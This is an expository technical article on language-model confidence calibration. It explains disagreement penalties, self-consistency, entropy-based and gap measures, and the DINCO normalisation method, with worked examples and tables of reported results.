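# Penalising a language model's confidence for incorrect alternative answers, and whether it improves calibration

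## Confidence, calibration and what a disagreement penalty is

A language model can give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. The number helps a reader only if it matches the model's accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Chat models' confidence is usually higher than their accuracy. One family of corrections uses the other answers that the same model would produce or endorse for the same question. The *main answer* is the one whose confidence is being corrected. An *alternative answer* is any other answer, sampled from the model or written by it, that conflicts with the main one. A *disagreement penalty* lowers the confidence in the main answer by an amount that grows with the model's support for the alternatives.

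Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give a clear example in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They asked GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of the Republic of Tunisia. The model answered 17 years, and when asked whether that was correct, it assigned a probability of 85% to "yes". The true answer is three years. In separate queries about "three years" and "11 years", the model assigned 90% to "yes" each time. A second version of the test asked for a percentage instead. The model's main answer was then two years, and it gave 100% to that answer and to seven other numbers of years.

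Djaït held the office for one length of time, so at most one of these answers can be true, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If 90% is right for "three years", the probability of "17 years" is at most 10%. A reader can therefore tell that the 85% is suspect without knowing how long Djaït served. The arithmetic does not show which number is wrong, however, and "11 years" counts against the main answer as heavily as "three years" does, although it is also incorrect. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the pattern to what they call suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information on a topic, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt raises the confidence it reports. On that account, high confidence in rival answers is a sign that the model is close to guessing.

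A model's *total confidence* is the sum of the confidences it gives, in separate queries, to mutually exclusive answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) states that this total should be at most 1, and exactly 1 when the answers cover every possibility. Chat models' totals are far higher. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, and presented each option to six open-weight models as if it were the model's own answer. The average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked for the confidence.

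### Three sources of confidence

Early calibration studies of language models used the probability of the generated text to measure confidence. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Both measures apply to one wording of an answer, even when other wordings state the same fact, so probability that goes to "the FBI" is not counted towards "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Some commercial services also withhold token probabilities.

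*Stated confidence* is what the model reports when asked how sure it is of an answer. The simplest method is to ask for a percentage, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) found that this tended to produce scores above 90 whatever the answer, at least with the OpenAI models of that time. The paper instead had the model choose between correct, incorrect and not sure, scored as 1, 0 and 0.5. Another method is to ask the model whether the answer is correct and compute P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the probabilities of the two replies. A model that puts 0.72 on "yes" and 0.08 on "no" has a stated confidence of 0.9. The literature calls this quantity P(True), after *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which found it poorly calibrated, with most values close to 50%, unless the prompt contained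 worked examples. In recent chat models, the values cluster near the top of the scale.

Models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. On MMLU, stated confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply. In a smaller test on GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8 to 22 points.

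*Self-consistency* estimates confidence without asking the model to state it. Researchers sample several answers to the same question and take the share that match the main answer, so if six out of ten match, the confidence is 0.6. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which used repeated sampling chiefly to raise accuracy and noted that agreement among the samples also gives an estimate of uncertainty. Some later work, such as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), uses the share of the most frequent answer, which may not be the one the model gave first. Because "3" and "three years" should count as the same answer, researchers often match answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that estimates whether one statement entails or contradicts another.

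Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A result about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence the researchers measured.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A *calibration curve* groups answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Lowering confidence moves answers to the left, which brings an overconfident model closer to the diagonal and takes an underconfident one further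 from it.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. With N answers in all and nₖ of them in bin k,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

so that large bins weigh more. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give a sense of the scale. They measured ECE on MMLU from the probabilities of the option letters, and for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 it was 0.04 before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 0.24 after it, in chat format. Accuracy rose over the same step from 68% to 73%. The exact value of an ECE depends on the choice of bins, so small differences between studies deserve little weight.

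The *Brier score* is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the calculation needs no bins. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%.

*Discrimination* is a separate property that describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged.

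An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 65 right, and three methods assign confidence to the same answers.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 95% for each right answer, 85% for each wrong one | 0.33 | 0.255 | 1 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 40% for the other 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 |

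The constant 65% falls into a single bin whose accuracy is also 65%, so the ECE is zero. But each of the 65 × 35 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading ECE alone for this reason. The method in the second row separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but its Brier score is slightly worse than the constant's because it gives every wrong answer 85% confidence. The third method, which is calibrated and also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, has the best Brier score.

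Lowering confidence by ten points on every answer can fix calibration, but it cannot change AUROC. A disagreement penalty improves discrimination only if it lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, which depends on whether wrong answers attract more disagreement.

Developers publish little that would help settle such questions for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The earlier GPT-4 report did include them.

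### Three forms of penalty

Most disagreement penalties follow one of three patterns. Here c is the raw confidence in the main answer, d is the share of sampled answers that disagree with it, S is the summed confidence in the alternatives, and s is the self-consistency. The *penalty strength* λ sets how much disagreement lowers the confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in its main answer (c = 0.9) and, when asked about each of two alternatives, gives them 40% and 20% (S = 0.6). Of ten sampled answers, four disagree with the main answer and six match it (d = 0.4, s = 0.6), and λ is 0.5.

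Subtraction takes off an amount proportional to the disagreement:

c − λd = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

Subtraction is easy to read but can give a value outside the range of a probability. An answer with c = 0.1 and d = 0.8 would score −0.3, so the result needs a floor at zero. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses the simplest version, where confidence is 1 minus the share of ten samples that contradict the answer. This is subtraction with c = 1 and λ = 1, and the model's own stated confidence is not used. An NLI model judges the contradictions, and a sample that neither matches nor contradicts the answer does not lower the confidence. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) lists a related measure, the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up. This measure ignores all other answers, so a split of six samples to four gives 0.2,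 while six samples against four different single answers give 0.5.

Division treats the alternatives as competitors for one fixed stock of probability:

c / (c + λS) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.75

With λ = 1 this is ordinary normalisation, which divides the main answer's confidence by the total, and gives 0.60. On its own, the formula fails when the model supports no alternative, because S is then zero and the result is 1, even if the model stated only 30% confidence in its answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who use the form with λ = 1, prevent this by keeping the denominator at 1 or above, which leaves the stated confidence unchanged when the total is below 1. They also give less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the main answer. In the mufti example, the weighted total over ten candidate answers was 6.19, and the confidence in "17 years" fell from 0.85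 to 0.14.

Mixing averages the raw confidence with self-consistency:

(1 − λ)c + λs = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Chen and Mueller's method, BSDetector, has this form. It gives a weight of 0.7 to the agreement among samples and 0.3 to the model's judgement of its own answer. Mixing is a penalty only when self-consistency is lower than the raw confidence. With equal weights, c = 0.5 and s = 0.9 give a higher figure of 0.70. If every sample either matches the main answer or conflicts with it, s equals 1 − d, and the formula becomes c − λ(d − (1 − c)). This subtracts for disagreement after allowing for the chance of error already implied by the stated confidence. If a model states 90%, only disagreement above 10% lowers its confidence.

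The three results nearly agree only because of the numbers chosen. The forms also use different evidence, because d and s come from what the model writes when it answers afresh, while S comes from what it endorses when shown a candidate. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that these often conflict. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest in only 592 cases. They therefore average two of the forms, normalised confidence and self-consistency, with equal weights. Experiments are needed to show how the choice of λ changes calibration and discrimination.

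### Disagreement and error

All three formulas use only what the model itself produces, so they can be applied to questions that no one has yet settled. But they measure disagreement, which is different from error. A right answer loses confidence when the model also supports wrong alternatives, while a wrong answer that the model repeats every time loses none. With d = 0 and s = 1, for example, subtraction leaves a confidence of 0.9 unchanged, and mixing at λ = 0.5 raises it to 0.95. Chen and Mueller noted the possibility of repeated wrong answers in 2023 and added the model's judgement of its own answer partly to catch them. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, call such cases "stably wrong" and found them when they drew ten answers per TriviaQA question from Llama-3-8B.

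A penalty for error itself needs an answer key, so it is best suited to training. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes reducing the model's reward by the gap between its confidence and the outcome, multiplied by a coefficient that the paper also writes as λ. Before that multiplication, an answer given at 90% confidence loses 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.1 if it is right. The penalty does not depend on alternative answers. Where no key exists, the paper suggests using self-consistency or the disagreement among several models instead, which would turn the error penalty back into a disagreement penalty. Finlay and colleagues train with the square of the gap. After training, such a model states its confidence on new questions without a key.

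Some methods use both the model's own behaviour and a small amount of labelled data. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds misleading hints to a classification question and records how often the model switches its prediction and how far its confidence moves. It then multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects this instability. Two parameters convert the instability into the factor, and *CaliDist* sets them by minimising the Brier score on a small set of questions with known answers. The method therefore needs labels once for each task, to set how severe the penalty is, and none for the questions it is later applied to.

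## Counting the sampled answers that disagree

Self-consistency is the simplest disagreement penalty because it doesn't need labelled questions or a stated confidence. The confidence it gives depends on how researchers draw the samples, which answers they treat as the same, and how they turn the number of samples that disagree into a penalty.

### Drawing and grouping samples

The program that runs a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give the same answer.

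Temperature affects the size of the penalty. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At temperature 0.4, sampling raises each probability to the power 1/0.4 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.89 and 0.11. The expected share of samples that disagree with the likelier answer drops from 30% to 11%, although the model is the same. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a range of temperatures on four question sets with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. AUROC was usually best at moderate temperatures, around 0.7, but the best temperature differed between question sets.

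The next step is to group the samples that give the same answer. A short program is enough for numbers and multiple-choice options. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, extracted the final number from each solution to a maths problem and treated 26 and 26.00 as equal. Free text needs more work. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had a second language model reduce each response to a short standard answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both count as "Paris". An NLI model can also match the answers. Matching too strictly treats two wordings of a right answer as competing answers, while matching too loosely groups answers that really disagree.

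Some methods score the similarity of each pair of samples from 0 to 1 instead of grouping them. The penalty is the average dissimilarity between the main answer and the other samples. This suits summaries and code, where two samples are rarely identical. The underlying assumption is that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025), using eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries. They found that it widely holds, although a single question may offer too few samples to confirm it. Questions with several right answers, the subject of *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), are an exception, because two samples can differ and both be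 right.

### The price of a dissenting sample

If k of n samples disagree with the main answer, its self-consistency is

1 − k/n

The answer starts with full confidence and loses 1/n for each sample that disagrees. With ten samples, each disagreement lowers the confidence by ten percentage points. This is the subtraction form of the penalty with a raw confidence of 1 and a penalty strength of 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin include the main answer in the count, so K further samples give n = K + 1. The main answer always matches itself, so with five further samples the confidence cannot fall below 1/6.

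Nakkiran and colleagues give a theoretical reason why 1/n may be the right penalty for some models. A base model has learned only to predict text. Suppose that, for each question in a group, it gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model would predict text better if it gave those answers less probability. Training rewards better prediction, so it should remove an error this simple, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer.

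Their experiments, on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, fit this account. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, the share of samples that gave the most common answer was close to the rate at which that answer was correct. Calibration was unreliable in instruction-tuned models. It was also unreliable when models reasoned step by step before answering, because a model often cannot predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Most people use instruction-tuned models, many of which reason before answering. For these models, there is no guarantee that 1/n is the right amount of confidence to subtract for each sample that disagrees.

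### Agreement, entropy and gap

Self-consistency ignores how the dissenting samples divide among themselves. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two measures that take this into account. They use the most common answer as the main answer. Let p₁ be its share of the samples, p₂ the share of the runner-up, and so on down to pₘ, where m is the number of distinct answers. The three measures are:

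- agreement = p₁
- entropy-based confidence = 1 − H / log m, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
- gap = p₁ − p₂

H is the entropy, which is zero when all samples agree and grows as they spread over more answers. Dividing by log m, the largest entropy possible with m distinct answers, keeps the result between 0 and 1. If all samples agree, log m is zero and the formula is undefined, so the confidence has to be set to 1 by convention.

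In one set of ten samples, six give the main answer, three give the same alternative answer and one gives something else (6–3–1). In a second set of ten, six give the main answer and the other four each give a different alternative (6–1–1–1–1). The table adds a set in which only one sample disagrees with the main answer.

| Ten samples | Agreement | Gap | Entropy-based confidence | Entropy H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
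| 9–1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 6–3–1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.23 |

Agreement is the same in the two sets with more disagreement, but the gap is smaller when there is one strong rival. Each sample that goes to the runner-up lowers the gap by 2/n, while any other dissenting sample lowers it by 1/n. In the 6–3–1 set, three samples lower the gap by 0.2 each and one lowers it by 0.1, taking it from 1 to 0.3.

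Entropy ranks the scattered set as less certain than the set with the strong rival, unless the researcher divides it by log m, which reverses the order. Dividing also penalises a first dissenting sample heavily. In the 9–1 row, one dissenting sample in ten lowers the confidence from 1 to 0.53. Which treatment of rivals is better depends on whether a model's wrong answers tend to concentrate on one alternative or scatter.

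Lyu and colleagues tested the measures on nine datasets of maths problems, multi-step questions, planning and family relationships, with 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4. The eleven models, which include GPT-4, are now several generations old. The table gives average Brier scores for six of the models (lower is better). The last column shows the best result from a method that does not count samples. That method is a form of stated confidence for the three OpenAI models and token probability for the others.

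| Model | Agreement | Gap | Entropy-based | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.478 |
| The same, with further training on preferences | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

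Counting samples beat the other methods with all three measures, and the choice of measure mattered less. Agreement was best for most open-weight models and for Codex, while the gap and entropy were slightly better for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Lyu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. The two Olmo rows fit that explanation, but they are the only pair that isolates the effect of this training. The gap is never higher than agreement, so it is a harsher penalty, which should help if training on preferences makes a model repeat an answer more often than its accuracy justifies.

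Lyu and colleagues also found that large models had better Brier scores when they wrote out an explanation before the answer, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration. These findings can both be true because the Brier score also improves when a model is right more often or when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. Reasoning can therefore improve the Brier score even as it makes the share of matching samples a worse estimate of accuracy.

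Arana and colleagues tested newer models, drawing five samples for each of 130 prompts that covered school maths, multiple-choice questions and formatting instructions. They used entropy without the division. AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.77, because GPT-4o made few mistakes. Much of the signal came from whether all five samples agreed. Discrimination was far better on formatting instructions (0.96) than on maths (0.68) or multiple choice (0.66). Raw entropy is not a probability, so these results do not measure calibration.

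### Samples that are silent

A biography or an encyclopaedia-style answer makes many claims, some right and some wrong, so researchers estimate confidence for each claim. They use a language model to split the text into single factual claims, then sample more full-length responses to the same prompt. An NLI model checks whether each of these responses supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

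Suppose that out of ten responses, four support a claim, one contradicts it and five are silent. The confidence depends heavily on what silence costs:

- If silence counts as much as contradiction, it is 4/10 = 0.4.
- If silent responses drop out of the count, it is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.
- If only contradictions count against the claim, it is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared the rule that counts silence in full with the rule that drops silent responses. It reported detailed results for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of prompts. Counting silence in full gave better calibration and discrimination in all nine combinations of model and prompt set. For Llama-3-8B on the biography prompts, ECE was 0.10 with silence counted and 0.37 with silent responses dropped, and AUROC was 0.83 and 0.64 respectively.

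The Brier score under the rule that drops silent responses was also 0.37. ECE and the Brier score match when nearly every claim gets a confidence close to 1, because both then equal the share of claims that are false. The match suggests that outright contradictions were rare. If a model invents an award for someone, its next biography of that person will probably leave the award out rather than deny it.

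*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of all three rules with other methods across several models. These versions average the NLI model's probabilities instead of counting responses. The simple support score, which gives a claim no credit for responses that don't address it, did as well as or better than more complex methods. One of those methods avoids such responses by turning each claim into a question and sampling answers to it, which requires many more calls to the model.

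On this evidence, when a model describes people, places or things, a sampled answer that omits a claim should lower confidence in that claim as much as one that contradicts it. This also lowers confidence in true but minor facts, since an answer has room for only some of what the model knows. The case for treating omissions this way is weaker when prompts leave the choice of content very open, because a response may omit a fact for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

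### Sampling noise

The share of matching samples is only an estimate of the share that unlimited sampling would give. If that true share is p, the standard error with n samples is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.7 and n = 10, the standard error is √0.021, or about 0.14, so estimates of 0.6 or 0.8 are common. Halving the standard error requires four times as many samples, so 40 samples reduce it to about 0.07.

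Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, show how this noise enters the squared error of the confidence. For a given answer,

expected squared error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. For a right answer with p = 0.7, ten samples give 0.021 + 0.09 = 0.111. More samples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, because it measures how far the model's own tendencies are from the truth.

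Sampling noise also worsens calibration directly. If the true share were 0.7 on every question and the model were right 70% of the time, calibration would be perfect with unlimited samples. With ten samples, the estimated share would be 0.9 for some questions and 0.5 for others, but accuracy would be 70% in both groups. The estimated share would differ from 0.7 by 0.11 on average, so sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of 0.11.

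Choosing the most common sampled answer as the main answer and then reporting its share of the same samples also inflates confidence. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one will usually appear more often by chance, and the leader's share of ten samples averages 0.62 instead of 0.50. The reported confidence is therefore too high in the cases where it should be lowest. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the main answer first and then measuring its share in a separate set of samples.

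The effect varies by question, since p(1 − p) is zero when a model always gives the same answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) drew ten samples from Gemma 3 4B on each of 2,000 questions. All ten were right on 48% of the questions and all ten were wrong on 36%. Extra samples would do little for questions the model always gets right, but their effect is harder to predict for questions it always gets wrong, because the ten wrong answers may be identical or all different.

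The first few extra samples help most. Lyu and colleagues varied the number with GPT-3.5-turbo and found that three to five samples were much more reliable than one, and that Brier scores usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared 5, 10 and 20 samples for predicting how often a model answers a question correctly, rather than whether one particular answer is right. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier score fell at each step on every dataset, in one case from 0.143 to 0.130 to 0.124. Another model had slightly worse scores with more samples on two datasets, so removing noise does not always help.

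Zhou and colleagues reduce the noise by using the probability of the text as well as the count. Their method discards sampled solutions with very low probability, then adds up the probabilities of the distinct solutions that reach each answer. They tested it on four sets of maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, drawing 64 or 128 samples per problem. Average ECE was 0.124, a small improvement on the 0.134 from self-consistency. At 128 samples the standard error is never above 0.045, so most of the remaining error must come from the model rather than the sampling.

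### Combining agreement with other evidence

Text probability covers only one wording of an answer, while agreement discards the probabilities altogether. CoCoA, a method from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiplies the two:

uncertainty = −log(probability of the answer's text) × average dissimilarity to the samples

The same amount of disagreement therefore produces more uncertainty when the text probability is low. With an average dissimilarity of 0.4, an answer with probability 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.09, and one with probability 0.2 has 0.64. In effect, the text probability sets the penalty strength for each answer. If every sample is identical, however, the product is zero whatever the text probability, so CoCoA assigns full confidence to an error that the model repeats every time.

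Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on base versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how much the average quality of the output improves when a user rejects the least certain answers, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, multiplying by disagreement raised the score from 0.41 to 0.45 on question answering and from 0.40 to 0.52 on translation. Adding the two quantities worked less well than multiplying them. These tests measured only how well the method ranks answers, not its calibration.

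In confidence-weighted voting, the model states a confidence with every sampled answer. The score is the total confidence for the most common answer divided by the total for all the answers. Suppose three of five samples give one answer at 90%, 80% and 80%, and the other two give different answers at 90% and 60%. The score is 250/400, or 0.63, compared with 0.60 for plain agreement (three of five). Because chat models' stated confidence is mostly high, the weighted score usually stays close to plain agreement. It also does not reflect the overall level of stated confidence, so five identical answers at 30% each score 1. Unlike asking the model about each alternative separately, this method cannot count an answer that never appears among the samples.

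In October 2025, Hobelsberger and colleagues compared both combinations with simpler methods. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on yes/no questions (BoolQ), questions about a given passage (SQuAD), trivia (TriviaQA) and school maths (GSM8K), with about 500 questions from most sets. The weighted vote used five samples and CoCoA used ten. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
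|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.183 / 0.646 | 0.124 / 0.573 | 0.309 / 0.700 | 0.335 / 0.548 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 0.168 / 0.636 | 0.113 / 0.746 | 0.233 / 0.690 | 0.145 / 0.736 |
| Average similarity of samples | not given | 0.149 / 0.758 | 0.134 / 0.793 | not given |
| Text probability | 0.203 / 0.673 | 0.122 / 0.836 | 0.147 / 0.841 | 0.104 / 0.838 |
| CoCoA | 0.160 / 0.687 | 0.062 / 0.844 | 0.167 / 0.841 | 0.081 / 0.786 |

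Text probability and CoCoA give the clearest comparison, because they score almost the same answers but only CoCoA includes the disagreement term. Adding that term improved calibration on three of the four sets, where ECE fell, but raised ECE on TriviaQA. It helped discrimination less, as AUROC hardly changed on three sets and fell from 0.838 to 0.786 on GSM8K. Vashurin and colleagues had warned that a general similarity score can miss small differences that matter in maths, which may explain the drop.

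Two problems limit what the ECE figures can support. Text probability and CoCoA do not produce numbers between 0 and 1, so Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled their scores using the lowest and nearly the highest values in each test set. An answer's confidence therefore depends on which other questions are in the set. Some figures are also inconsistent. For the weighted vote on GSM8K, the paper gives an accuracy of 78% and an average confidence of 47%. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between the two, 0.31, but the paper reports 0.145. If the averages are right, the weighted vote made a very overconfident model underconfident.

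The remaining option is to average agreement with stated confidence, as BSDetector does. *Atomic Calibration* found that averaging a sample-based score with the model's judgement of its own claim improved calibration, while averaging two scores of the same kind helped little. It also notes that a plain average treats scores of 0 and 1 the same as 0.4 and 0.6, although the first pair differs far more. One of its remedies multiplies the average by 1 − k|d|, where d is the difference between the scores. With the suggested k of 0.02, this lowers confidence by at most 2%.

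Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested the average of agreement and stated confidence on three open-weight models that reason at length before answering. Across three maths tasks, stated confidence from a single sample had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average reached 0.84 with two samples. With eight samples, stated confidence alone reached 0.81 and agreement alone 0.79. In the sciences, the two-sample average raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80, and in the humanities from 0.69 to 0.75. Any weighting that included both measures did about equally well.

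Part of the reason is probably that, with two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most answers tied, and the stated confidence breaks the ties. The two measures also contain different information, since their rankings of the questions were least alike with few samples, which is when combining them helped most. Agreement was weaker when one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned at length than when it reasoned little. Del and colleagues left out ECE because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement from a few samples is coarse. Their results therefore show that the mixture improves discrimination, but not whether it brings confidence closer to accuracy.

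## Dividing confidence by the total given to alternatives

Counting samples penalises an answer only for alternatives that the model writes, but a model may also assign high confidence to alternatives it rarely writes. DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), which Wang and Stengel-Eskin presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the model judge the alternatives directly. It divides the stated confidence in the main answer by the total confidence over all the candidate answers, then averages the result with self-consistency.

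### How the method works

The first step is to find alternatives that the model would rate highly, because an implausible one adds almost nothing to the total. Judging every possible answer would take too many queries, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin find the answers the model is most likely to write using beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. Random sampling would mostly repeat the same few answers. Commercial services rarely offer beam search, but some provide the probabilities of the top few tokens. With those, the researchers look for places in the main answer where another token was also likely and have the model complete an answer from that token.

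Next, the model judges each candidate in a separate query, and the stated confidence is usually the probability it gives to "yes". The queries are separate because a model that sees all the candidates together can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers add up, which would hide the inconsistency the method relies on.

Some candidates repeat each other or restate the main answer. An NLI model compares them, and each alternative gets two weights:

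- uniqueness = 1 / (the sum, over all the alternatives, of the probability that each one entails this one)
- contradiction = the probability that this alternative and the main answer contradict each other, averaged over the two orders in which the NLI model can read them

The sum in the first weight includes the alternative itself, so two alternatives with the same meaning get a uniqueness of about 1/2 each and together count as one alternative. An alternative that restates the main answer gets a contradiction weight near 0.

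In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B was asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. It answered "a gun" with a stated confidence of 1.00. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Alternative | Stated confidence | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
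| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two jar-of-pickles answers count as one alternative, and "a secret weapon" hardly counts because a gun can be a secret weapon. Including the main answer's own 1.00, the total is 5.91, so the confidence in "a gun" falls to 1.00/5.91, or 0.17. The reference answer is "a machine gun", so a lenient marker would accept "a gun", but it lost five-sixths of its confidence.

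If c is the stated confidence in the main answer, cᵢ the confidence in alternative i, and uᵢ and kᵢ its uniqueness and contradiction weights, the divided confidence is

c / max(1, c + Σ uᵢkᵢcᵢ)

DINCO's final score is the average of this figure and self-consistency.

### The assumption behind the division

Wang and Stengel-Eskin derive the division from a simple model of overconfidence. Suppose a model has an underlying confidence t(a) in each answer a, and that seeing the answer in the prompt multiplies this confidence by a bias factor b. The reported confidence is then

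r(a) = b · t(a)

The factor can differ between questions, and it should be larger where the model knows little. Within one question, the derivation assumes that b is the same for every rival answer, since the model judges them all with the same knowledge. It also assumes that the underlying confidences are coherent, so that over a complete set of mutually exclusive answers they add up to 1. It follows that

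Σ r(a) = b · Σ t(a) = b

The total confidence is therefore equal to the bias factor, and dividing by it recovers the underlying confidence.

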